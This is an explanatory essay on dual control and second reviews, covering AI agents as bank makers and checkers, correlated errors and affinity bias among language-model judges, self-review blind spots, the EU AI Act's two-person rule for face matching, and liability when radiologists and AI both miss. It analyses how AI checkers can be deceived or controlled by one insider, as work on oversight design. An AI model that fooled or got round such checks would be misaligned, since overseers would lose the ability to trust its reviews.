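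In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In one of its case studies, an AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and bank staff approve each rule before it takes effect. The Asian Banker reports that the draft also discusses the limits of human review and the use of AI to monitor AI.

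The FSB's final guidance in October gave human oversight a larger role. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for dual control, which banks designed around human weaknesses. A bank that gives an agent a login and a place in the staff directory may also assume that the agent can fill any role an employee can.

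The guidance lets banks choose the triggers. Payment amount is an obvious one, but an amount limit alone would miss a stream of small wrong payments, so a bank would also want triggers for new recipients, changed account details and the total an agent approves in a day.

American regulators have said less. Their new guidance on testing models, SR 26-2, leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, according to Cutover's *Agents Can't Mark Their Own Homework* (2026). Regulators still expect banks to have suitable controls. When a checker agent reviews a maker agent's work, one agent's output becomes the other's input. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the regulators' approach leaves nobody clearly responsible in such cases.

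### Who can change the second pair of eyes?

Dual control has to prevent theft as well as catch mistakes, and for preventing theft, the checker's accuracy matters less than who controls the checker. A person who controls both a software agent and the other approval can steal without an accomplice, because the agent follows its settings. This undermines software's apparent advantage over a human checker, which is that it can't be bribed.

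The table assumes that the checker would stop the theft unless somebody corrupts it:

| Maker | Checker | People needed for a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Employee B | 2 |
| Agent that B controls | Employee B | 1 |
| Agent that C controls | Employee B | 2 |
| Employee A | Agent that A controls | 1 |
| Employee A | Agent whose settings only C and D together can change | 3 |

In the second and fourth rows, the bank's records would show approvals from two logins, although one person was behind both. The situation in the second row could arise innocently, because it seems natural for an agent's supervisor to assign its tasks and also approve its work. That is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it doesn't provide dual control against fraud.

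The arrangement in the last row is stronger than two employees, provided the bank also puts the agent's settings under dual control. The people who can change its instructions, thresholds or access rights should have no role in preparing or approving payments, and any change should require two of them. The bank also has to protect the agent's login at least as well as an employee's, and keep a log that neither the payment team nor the agent's administrators can edit. These precautions matter more for the agent than for one employee, because a corrupt checker can pass only the payments they review, while a changed setting can affect every payment the agent handles.

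An agent can also be deceived, as people can, and a false invoice that fools one copy will probably fool every other copy. This is a good reason to have at least one human approve large payments without relying on the agent's conclusion.

### What a bank would have to record

Banks publish almost nothing that would show whether a person and an agent catch more errors than two people. The $81 trillion credit became public only because somebody showed the Financial Times an internal report. According to Gandel and Franklin, the report showed that Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, after 13 the year before. A near miss is a payment of the wrong amount that the bank recovers. Nobody can work out the checkers' miss rate from these counts without knowing how many errors the checkers stopped. BNY's managers have a dashboard of missed transactions and approval outcomes,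 so BNY may already have some of the necessary data.

A bank could learn a lot from a fairly small study that randomly sends some payments to an employee and others to an agent for checking. The study would record what the maker entered, what the checker decided and which version of the agent was running.

The first is how often each maker is wrong. In the example above, the rates were 2% and 0.5%. Specialists would have to recheck about 900 corrections from each maker, before the ordinary checker changed anything, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At five minutes each, that is about 150 hours of work.

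The second rate is how often the checker misses a maker's error. A few dozen planted errors from each kind of maker would be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 60%, as long as the system blocked every planted payment before release. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of payments that go out wrong. Measuring that share directly would take far more work, because distinguishing 12 wrong payments in 3,000 from 9 in 3,000 would require rechecking about 55,000 payments in each group.

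Banks would also learn of some real errors within days, when a supplier complains or the accounts don't balance. But complaints are a biased sample, since an overpaid recipient has less reason to complain than an underpaid one.

None of this would measure protection against theft. Attempts are too rare and too varied for a bank to compare rates, and a thief chooses the weakest point instead of a random one. For fraud, the most useful record is a current list of who can prepare payments, who can approve them and who can change each agent. An auditor can search that list for anyone who could control both the preparation and the approval of a payment.

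## Do two language models make the same mistakes?

A company may use one language model to extract the end dates from 2,000 leases, write a program or match invoices to orders, and a second to check the result before anyone acts on it. The company may think it is using two different models when both are the same model under different names. Many AI products send their requests to a model that another company built, so two competing products may rely on the same one. Different developers also train their models on much of the same public text, and some train them on the output of other models.

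Programmers already use AI to review AI-written code on a large scale. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million proposed code changes written by AI agents, of which 248,641 had at least one AI review. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (some had both kinds of review). Some of these different products may have used the same model, because the public records show only the product's name.

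### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two good models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. If each answers 90% of questions correctly, by chance alone both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%.

Now suppose their results match on 88% of questions. That is 6 of the possible 18 points above chance, a ratio of 0.33. Both models must then be wrong together on 4% of questions instead of 1%. Two weaker models that are each right 60% of the time would match on 52% of questions by chance. If they match on 68%, that is 16 of the possible 48 points above chance, which is also 0.33. The errors of the two pairs overlap to the same degree, although the first pair looks much more alike by raw agreement. When both models in a pair are equally accurate, this ratio equals the error correlation in the joint-miss formula.

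Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a refined version called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts for less than a confident answer. If we ignore the probabilities and assume four options per question, the two models with 90% accuracy would agree by chance on 81.3% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, they agree on 86.4% of all questions, and CAPA is 0.27.

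When a reviewer works out an answer and compares it with the first one, two wrong answers reveal a problem only if they differ. In this example, the second model would miss 24% of the first model's mistakes. If the models' errors were unrelated and they chose wrong options at random, it would miss only about 3%.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

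| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also pick the same one more often than chance.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

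Two models gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same underlying architecture (by 7.6 percentage points on Hugging Face) or came from the same company (by 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm). The rate of shared wrong answers also rose when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 14 points on Helm and about 5 on Hugging Face.

A buyer can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

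### Judges that favour similar models

Companies also use language models to judge the work of other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models score the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble the judges more. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

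For example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 41% against 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer people like themselves. It can arise without favouritism because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. If a company uses one model to choose another to do its work, and then keeps the first as reviewer, the two could therefore share unusually many mistakes.

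Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This doesn't seem to be because good models fail only on hard questions, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But as in breast screening, two more accurate reviewers can still miss fewer errors even if their mistakes overlap more.

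### Tests from 2026

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, in which n is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

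The nine language-model judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, a pair provides about as much as 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas unanimous errors would be extremely rare among independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies barely lowered the correlation, which was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product labels, found a clearer difference (0.53 within families and 0.34 between them). In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at 0.64–0.67 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably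 more alike. Removing items with suspect answers in the answer key changed the shared errors very little, which suggests that mistakes in the key don't explain most of the correlation.

It is less clear that two people would make fewer of the same mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones, but the "correct" answer was whatever most people had chosen, so the human majority could never be wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. But those people answered different questions from the models, and an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong together. In English breast screening, the correlation between two radiologists' misses was about 0.46, so a correlation of 0.39 between two models is not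 unusually high.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) extended Kohli's test to 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found that the models together were still worth only about two independent votes. They also found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker ones could make the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate, because the strong models had been repeating one another's judgments.

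Two other results make it less clear that better models are becoming more alike. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found that the most similar pairs among 12 models were pairs of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 failed on the most distinctive set of questions. But its measure of overlap doesn't correct for accuracy, and models that fail more often overlap more by chance. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that more capable models agree more with each other but not with people. Agreement between models rose from 2024 to 2026, but agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so the models may be converging partly on the answers people give.

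### The same model in a new conversation

The cheapest option is to have a model review its own work, but it often overlooks its own mistakes, though it may know enough to correct them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed models an error either as part of their own answer or as somebody else's. Of the errors Claude Sonnet 4 could correct when they were presented as somebody else's, it failed to correct 41.4% when they appeared in its own answer. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced this by 89.3%.

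Deleting the earlier conversation seems to work better than asking a model to be careful. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested models that had answered wrongly because of a false claim earlier in the conversation. Asking them to check their facts restored normal performance in 3 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews work better in a new session, using 30 programs, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 found 27.1% of the errors when it saw only the finished work in a new session. A second review in the original session found 22.7% and raised more false alarms, but a single review in that session found 28.3%. The new session was therefore clearly better only than reviewing twice in the original one.

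*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reviewer with no memory of writing the code was much more useful. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to submit either the draft or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Correct after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
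|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 faulty programs when it reviewed its own work. Two copies of a model can therefore catch each other's mistakes, presumably because some mistakes happen by chance in a single attempt rather than because the model lacks knowledge. Claude's results did not improve when it reviewed its own work, though it had only ten faulty drafts to fix.

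### A model from another company

Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's programs than GPT-5.5 did. This could be because the two models make different mistakes, but Claude was also the better programmer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the models were just as different, but the results got worse. Claude alone got 91.4% of the problems right at 23 cents a problem, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer got 89.7% right at 44 cents, so a company with access to both models should have let Claude write the code.

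The same problem affects the main result of *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which reused the 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of them, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the GPT-5.4 review alone found 64 errors, while the first Claude review found 56 and its repeats found only 37 and 29. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance.

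Song's counts imply an error correlation of 0.31 between Claude and GPT-5.4, and of 0.36 or 0.49 between two Claude reviews, depending on which repeat is used as the second review. That suggests some benefit from using a different model, but the data are weak because Song could not verify the records of the Claude reviews. The program that matched findings to errors may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it searched for Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

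Larger tests have found similar results. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models check answers to nine kinds of problem. They defined the gain from checking as the share of correct answers among those the checker accepted, minus the share among all answers. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Some newer models already checked their work while solving the problem, which may be why a separate self-check added little.

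A second model from a different company is therefore worth trying, provided it is about as good as the first. The organization using the models should still measure how often they make the same mistakes on its own work, as it should with two image-reading systems.

Less evidence supports hiding information from the reviewer. When Song withheld the original request, the combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms rose by 2–3 points for two weaker reviewers and did not rise for the strongest. Song did not test whether these changes were due to chance. A reviewer without the request also can't notice that the work does something the customer never asked for. None of these studies tested the closest equivalent of blind reading, in which the reviewer must commit to an answer before seeing the first answer.

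A human may be a more independent partner for a language model than a second model is. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on software bugs, half of which human reviewers had caught before the code went into use. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs the humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, Claude and the humans would have found about 82% of the bugs, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.17. The count leaves out bugs that nobody ever found, as in screening without follow-up, so the true correlation is probably higher. AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on the company's own code.

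### Checks that don't need a second opinion

AI reviewers still accept a lot of bad work that looks good. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models accepted between 45% and 78% of plausible but wrong software fixes, depending on the model and how much effort it used. These rates are high partly because the tests that decided which fixes were wrong were unusually strict. Having seen the right answer in training didn't seem to help, since Opus accepted more of the wrong fixes on problems whose official solution it could fully recall.

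Running the program avoids relying on either model's opinion. If perfect tests had been used to choose between each draft and its reviewed version in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, 109 of the 116 programs would have been correct when Claude wrote the drafts, whichever model reviewed them. The result would have been the same when GPT-5.5 wrote the drafts and Claude reviewed them. The working drafts of the 13 programs that GPT-5.5 broke would have been kept. Real tests are incomplete, so the benefit would be smaller, but here a good test would have mattered more than the choice of reviewer.

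In another coding experiment, *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), two cheaper Claude models repaired more violations of a project's rules with external feedback than with comments from GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer. The two setups also differed in the number of attempts the models got and in other ways, so the source of the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

Such checks are possible when an answer is easier to test than to find. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains from checking in mathematics and logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and smaller gains on questions of fact, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Much office work involves both kinds of task. Suppose a model reads 400 invoices from a supplier and reports the total. A spreadsheet can add up the extracted amounts and catch any mistake in the addition, but it won't reveal that the model read £1,500 as £1,900. A second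 model reading the same blurred scan might make the same mistake. Comparing the total with the supplier's statement would show a £400 difference, and the second model could then help find the invoice that caused it.

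## When does the law require two human beings?

A company that has one language model check another can usually decide whether a person should check too, but for a few decisions the law requires two people. The clearest such rule written with AI in mind is Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

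The AI therefore never counts as one of the two reviewers. It proposes a match, and two humans must both confirm it. In screening programmes, by contrast, a flag from either reader is usually enough to recall a woman or send her case to arbitration. Requiring both to agree makes sense here because the main fear is a false alarm, which could get an innocent person arrested or banned. However, two people will also reject more correct matches than one would.

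### Which matches need two people?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three conditions for remote biometric identification. The system must be meant to establish who somebody is, it must do so without that person's active involvement, and it must compare their biometric data with a reference database. The draft dates from 19 May 2026 and is not strictly binding, but regulators are likely to follow it, according to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Its examples include some surprises:

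| Use of AI | Remote biometric identification? |
|---|---|
| Searching for offenders' faces in stadium footage after an incident | Yes |
| Identifying a suspected burglar from a camera on private property | Yes |
| Finding public figures in a broadcaster's archive | Yes |
| Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport chip | No, it only confirms a claimed identity |
| Checking fans against a list of banned people at a stadium gate | No, the fans step up to the camera |
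| Comparing a police photo taken in custody with a database | No, the suspect takes part |
| Following somebody by their red scarf | No, a scarf is not biometric data |

The two-person rule covers somebody filmed in the street but not a suspect in custody, although a wrong match could do as much harm to either. A broadcaster may also need two employees to confirm that the man in an old clip is a former minister. It could avoid this if the system's provider shows that the software does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Requiring a human to be involved is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category.

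Article 14(5) lifts the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the authorities with the most power over the person identified. Police are exempt only if a law makes that judgment, but a government that wants to spare them the second check can pass such a law.

Suppose investigators have clear footage of a stabbing and compare the attacker's face with a police database. The Commission's draft treats this as "initial identification", which does not need the prior authorisation that the Act requires for some later searches for a suspect. If national law also removes the two-person rule, one officer might be the only person to check the match before the police act on it. The Act's general duties on human oversight would still apply.

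In one of the draft's examples, police searching for a terrorist get a ranked list of likely candidates and must corroborate it with other evidence. Corroboration may protect an innocent candidate better than a second look at the same face, because evidence such as a phone record placing him in another city doesn't depend on how much he looks like the terrorist.

None of this applies yet. The rules for this group of high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 and did not change the wording of Article 14(5). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European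 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

### Two officers, one match score

Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify the match "separately", which is weaker than requiring them to judge it independently. Two officers at different desks could each see the same pair of photographs under the same "94% match" score and click "confirm", and that score could mislead both of them.

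Suppose the system proposes 1,000 wrong matches, and each officer would confirm 200 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both officers confirm the same 40. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 carry a high score, and that each officer confirms 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Each officer still confirms 200, but they both confirm the same 80 instead of 40. If the score had no effect but the second officer saw the first one's decision and repeated it half the time, judging independently otherwise, both would confirm the same 120.

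Hiding the score and the first decision would help, but the officers would still make some of the same mistakes. The software has searched perhaps millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's. If the suspect isn't in the database, the top candidate is an innocent person who looks very much like him, and two careful officers may both be fooled. A larger database makes this worse because it is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

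*Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text, sets few requirements beyond having two people (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. A log with two names and times would show that both people clicked, but the second could have done so three seconds after the first, without checking properly.

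The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, isn't binding but goes a bit further. For remote biometric identification, it tells organisations to have a procedure that ensures two people verify the match separately, but its instructions on that procedure don't specify what each person may see. More usefully, it recommends a "forced error mode" for all high-risk systems, in which the system deliberately produces mistakes to test whether its users rely on it too much. An organisation could use this to plant wrong matches and count how many get past one officer and how many get past both. That would measure the overlap directly, which the log can't do.

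Regulators will need a test of this kind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that effective human oversight is much harder to test against fixed standards than a system's documentation, security or accuracy. An inspector with a checklist can easily confirm that two trained people approved each match, but not whether the second would ever have rejected one, because that depends on behaviour the organisation may never have measured.

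A stricter procedure would take little extra work. Each officer could get the suspect's image and six similar faces, including the system's candidate, with no scores shown, and record a choice before learning the other officer's. This resembles a police line-up. An officer who picked one of the other five faces, or none, would give a warning about the system's match that a "confirm" button could not produce.

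### Older rules for two people

Most laws that require two people were written before anyone thought of replacing one of them with software. The purpose of the second person varies from law to law, which affects how much would be lost if an AI replaced that person.

| Rule | The two people | Could AI be one of them now? |
|---|---|---|
| EU banking law | Two people who effectively direct the bank | No |
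| German breast screening | Two physicians who read each mammogram | No |
| British breast screening | Two trained readers, not always doctors | In a trial |
| Abortion Act 1967 | Two registered medical practitioners | No |
| Mental Health Act 1983 | Two registered medical practitioners | No |

Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank gets a licence only if at least two people effectively direct its business. They don't both have to approve each decision, unlike the two departments that must both approve a risky German loan. The rule ensures that no bank depends entirely on one person, who might be dishonest or fall ill. Directors must have a good reputation and enough knowledge, experience and time. These criteria are meant for people, and the German Banking Act defines managers as natural persons. The EU's 2024 revision of the directive tightened these suitability checks and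 did not allow software to serve as a director. But a bank would still meet the two-person requirement if both directors relied on the same AI summary of its risks.

German screening rules come closer to the principle behind blind reading. A directive from the Federal Joint Committee, which decides what public health insurance covers, requires two physicians to read each mammogram independently. AI can assist them or act as a third reader, as it did in the German studies by Eisemann and colleagues and by Lehnen and colleagues. Because the rules specify physicians, the authorities would have to change them before AI could routinely replace one of the two. PRAIM's estimate of how many readings AI could save is a reason to consider that change.

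In Britain, the screening programme's standards require double reading, but no Act of Parliament does, so the programme can try a different arrangement without new legislation. It is doing so in the EDITH trial, where AI takes the second reader's place in one of the three arms. Of the five rules in the table, this is the only one where AI already fills one of the two places, though only in a trial. The second reader also needn't be a doctor, since trained radiographers read mammograms too.

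The EU AI Act does not itself require a second radiologist to read mammograms, because Article 14(5) doesn't apply to them. Software that reads mammograms is a medical device, and according to National Law Review, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, later than to biometric systems. The people who use the software will then have to be able to oversee and overrule it.

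The European Commission's current breast cancer guidelines favour two AI-supported radiologists over one. They are only advice, so a country may depart from them if its own rules allow.

Under the Abortion Act 1967, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, a doctor who ends a pregnancy is protected from prosecution only if two registered medical practitioners have formed the opinion, in good faith, that the case meets one of the Act's grounds, except in an emergency. This requirement has little to do with catching mistakes, and the Act doesn't require either practitioner to examine the woman. In 2012 inspectors found evidence at 14 NHS sites that doctors had been signing the certificates in advance and leaving a colleague to fill in the patient's details later, so that only one person had judged the case.

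In 2007, a House of Commons committee found no good evidence that requiring a second doctor's signature for an abortion protected women or doctors, at least in the first three months of pregnancy, and recommended dropping the requirement. Northern Ireland's 2020 rules require only one medical professional's opinion up to 12 weeks. In June 2025, the Commons voted to stop prosecuting women in England and Wales for ending their own pregnancies, but the vote left the two-doctor rule in place for doctors. Where legislators have decided that a second doctor's opinion adds nothing, they have removed the requirement. Nobody seems to want software to provide that opinion instead, which is reasonable if it served no purpose.

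The Mental Health Act 1983 is a better model for having two people notice different things. Before a hospital in England or Wales can detain a patient for treatment, two doctors must normally examine the patient in person and recommend detention. At least one must have approved experience in mental disorder, and one should, if practicable, already know the patient. Separate regulations exclude doctors with certain financial or professional ties. The doctors may examine the patient together, so each may know the other's view, but they bring different knowledge. An AI system can't be one of the two because it can't be a registered practitioner, but it might give one doctor facts from a long medical record that the other has never read.

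### Who answers for a joint miss?

If a radiologist and an AI both overlook a cancer, the patient can still hold people and companies responsible, but it's less clear which ones. For example, one passage of the Spanish guide places final responsibility with the people at the provider and at the organisation using the system, while another, on automation bias, places final responsibility for a decision with the people who interact with the system. A hospital relying on the first passage and a software company relying on the second could each conclude that the other should pay.

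The maker of the AI may become easier to sue in Europe. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by a defective system won't need to prove that its maker was careless. But a missed cancer doesn't prove that the system was defective. If the maker promised a sensitivity of 90%, the system can miss 1 cancer in 10 and still work as described.

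That leaves the radiologist as the obvious person to blame, and a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that an AI's correct answer can make the radiologist's position worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how the researchers gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

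2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share who sided with the patient's side in four versions of each case:

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and how rarely it misses things | 34.0% | 56.4% |
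| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality much more harshly when an AI had correctly flagged it than when the AI had missed it too. When both missed it, their judgments did not clearly differ from those in a case without AI. The AI's miss helped the radiologist more when jurors also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of patients it clears who do have the condition. If an AI is wrong about only 1 in 1,200 of the people it clears, its miss makes the case look hard, so the radiologist's miss seems easier to forgive.

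The participants read short descriptions on their own. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. The participants also judged only cases in which the radiologist was wrong. They saw none of the many cases in which a radiologist rightly overruled the AI and spared a patient further tests.

### How fear of a lawsuit favours the machine

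The legally safest course for a radiologist is to accept an AI flag, even when it looks wrong. Dismissing a correct flag leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury, while accepting a wrong one sends a healthy patient for another test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit.

A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure might be. Suppose a radiologist recalls anyone whose chance of disease seems above 2% after taking the AI's result into account, which amounts to treating a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that the radiologist avoids misses only because of the risk of losing in court, and that this risk follows the percentages for the brain bleed. If the AI has flagged the patient, a miss is about 1.3 times as bad for the radiologist as it would be without AI, and the radiologist should recall anyone with a chance above 1.5%. If the AI has cleared the patient and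 a jury would learn how rarely the AI misses disease, a miss is only 0.6 times as bad as it would be without AI, and the cut-off rises to 3.3%.

The radiologist would then treat two patients with the same 2.5% chance of disease differently, recalling the one the AI had flagged and sending the other home. The 2.5% already takes the AI's result into account, so the fear of a lawsuit makes the radiologist count that result twice. The effect is smaller in the lung cancer case, where the cut-offs are about 1.6% and 2.2%.

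Some of this pressure could be useful, because arbitrators seem to trust AI flags too little, and the threat of a lawsuit might lead them to recall a few more women who have cancer. The pressure to agree with the AI when it flags nothing does more harm to double reading. It means a radiologist faces the least legal risk for missing a cancer that the AI also missed. Those misses are the worst for the patient, because no other reviewer is left to catch them.

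Neither effect has been shown in practice. Bernstein and colleagues measured how the public judges radiologists, not how radiologists respond. In Stockholm, arbitrators dismissed 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised, which suggests they were not afraid to contradict it. But Swedish patients can claim compensation from an insurance scheme without proving that a doctor was at fault, so the Stockholm result is weak evidence about American radiologists, who may have to face a jury.

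A follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, points to a partial remedy. In it, 282 mock jurors read about another missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% of participants thought this fell short of the duty of care. The share was about 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026).

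If lawyers take notice, hospitals will have a financial reason to introduce a blind first reading, which also protects the independence of the two readings. But the second radiologist looked twice and the first only once, so jurors may have rewarded the extra effort rather than the order. A hospital could also adopt the procedure mainly for show. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who judged the mammogram first were almost as likely to end up with the AI's wrong answer as those who saw its suggestion first. A blind reading that cannot be withdrawn would protect the patient as well as the doctor.

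### Accountability or a better check?

One argument for two-person rules is that human reviewers can be held to account in ways that software can't. An officer who confirms a wrong match can explain the decision to a court, and a doctor who signs carelessly can lose their licence. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it has no career or reputation to lose. The person affected may also be entitled to more than accuracy. Someone facing arrest because software matched them to a suspect has good reason to want two people to take responsibility for the decision, even if a second computer would make slightly fewer mistakes.

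Two signatures can also weaken accountability, because each person can assume the other has checked properly. The doctors who signed blank abortion certificates could be identified, but the rule still didn't make them consider the case. Nurses early in their careers caught fewer errors when they expected a colleague to check after them. If two officers relied on the same software score to confirm a wrong match that led to an arrest, each can blame the other or the software.

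The other objection is that a rule requiring two humans may preserve the weaker of two checks. In ScreenTrustCAD, if the law had forbidden pairing one radiologist with AI, 11 women would have missed an earlier diagnosis, or about 2 in every 10,000 screened. The same law would have allowed two radiologists and AI together, who found the most cancers. A two-human rule therefore stops a programme from using AI to save staff, but not from using it to find more cancers. This is a modest drawback for a well-staffed programme. For one that can't fill its posts, the alternative to one radiologist and AI may be a long delay before anyone reads the mammogram.

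The objection to requiring two people is therefore strongest in screening, where the second reader is there to catch errors and follow-up eventually shows which pair catches them better. It is much weaker for face recognition, where a wrongly identified person may be unable to prove the mistake, the authority may never record it, and no trial has compared two officers with an officer and a second AI. Until one does, requiring two people seems sensible, provided they do more than approve the same score.

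The EU still has time to make that more likely before December 2027. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the other duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It could use them to explain that a verification counts as separate only if each person records a judgment before seeing the other's, and to recommend hiding the match score until both have done so. The logs that the Act already provides for could store what each person had seen when deciding, so that an inspector could check whether each had made their own judgment or merely clicked to confirm.
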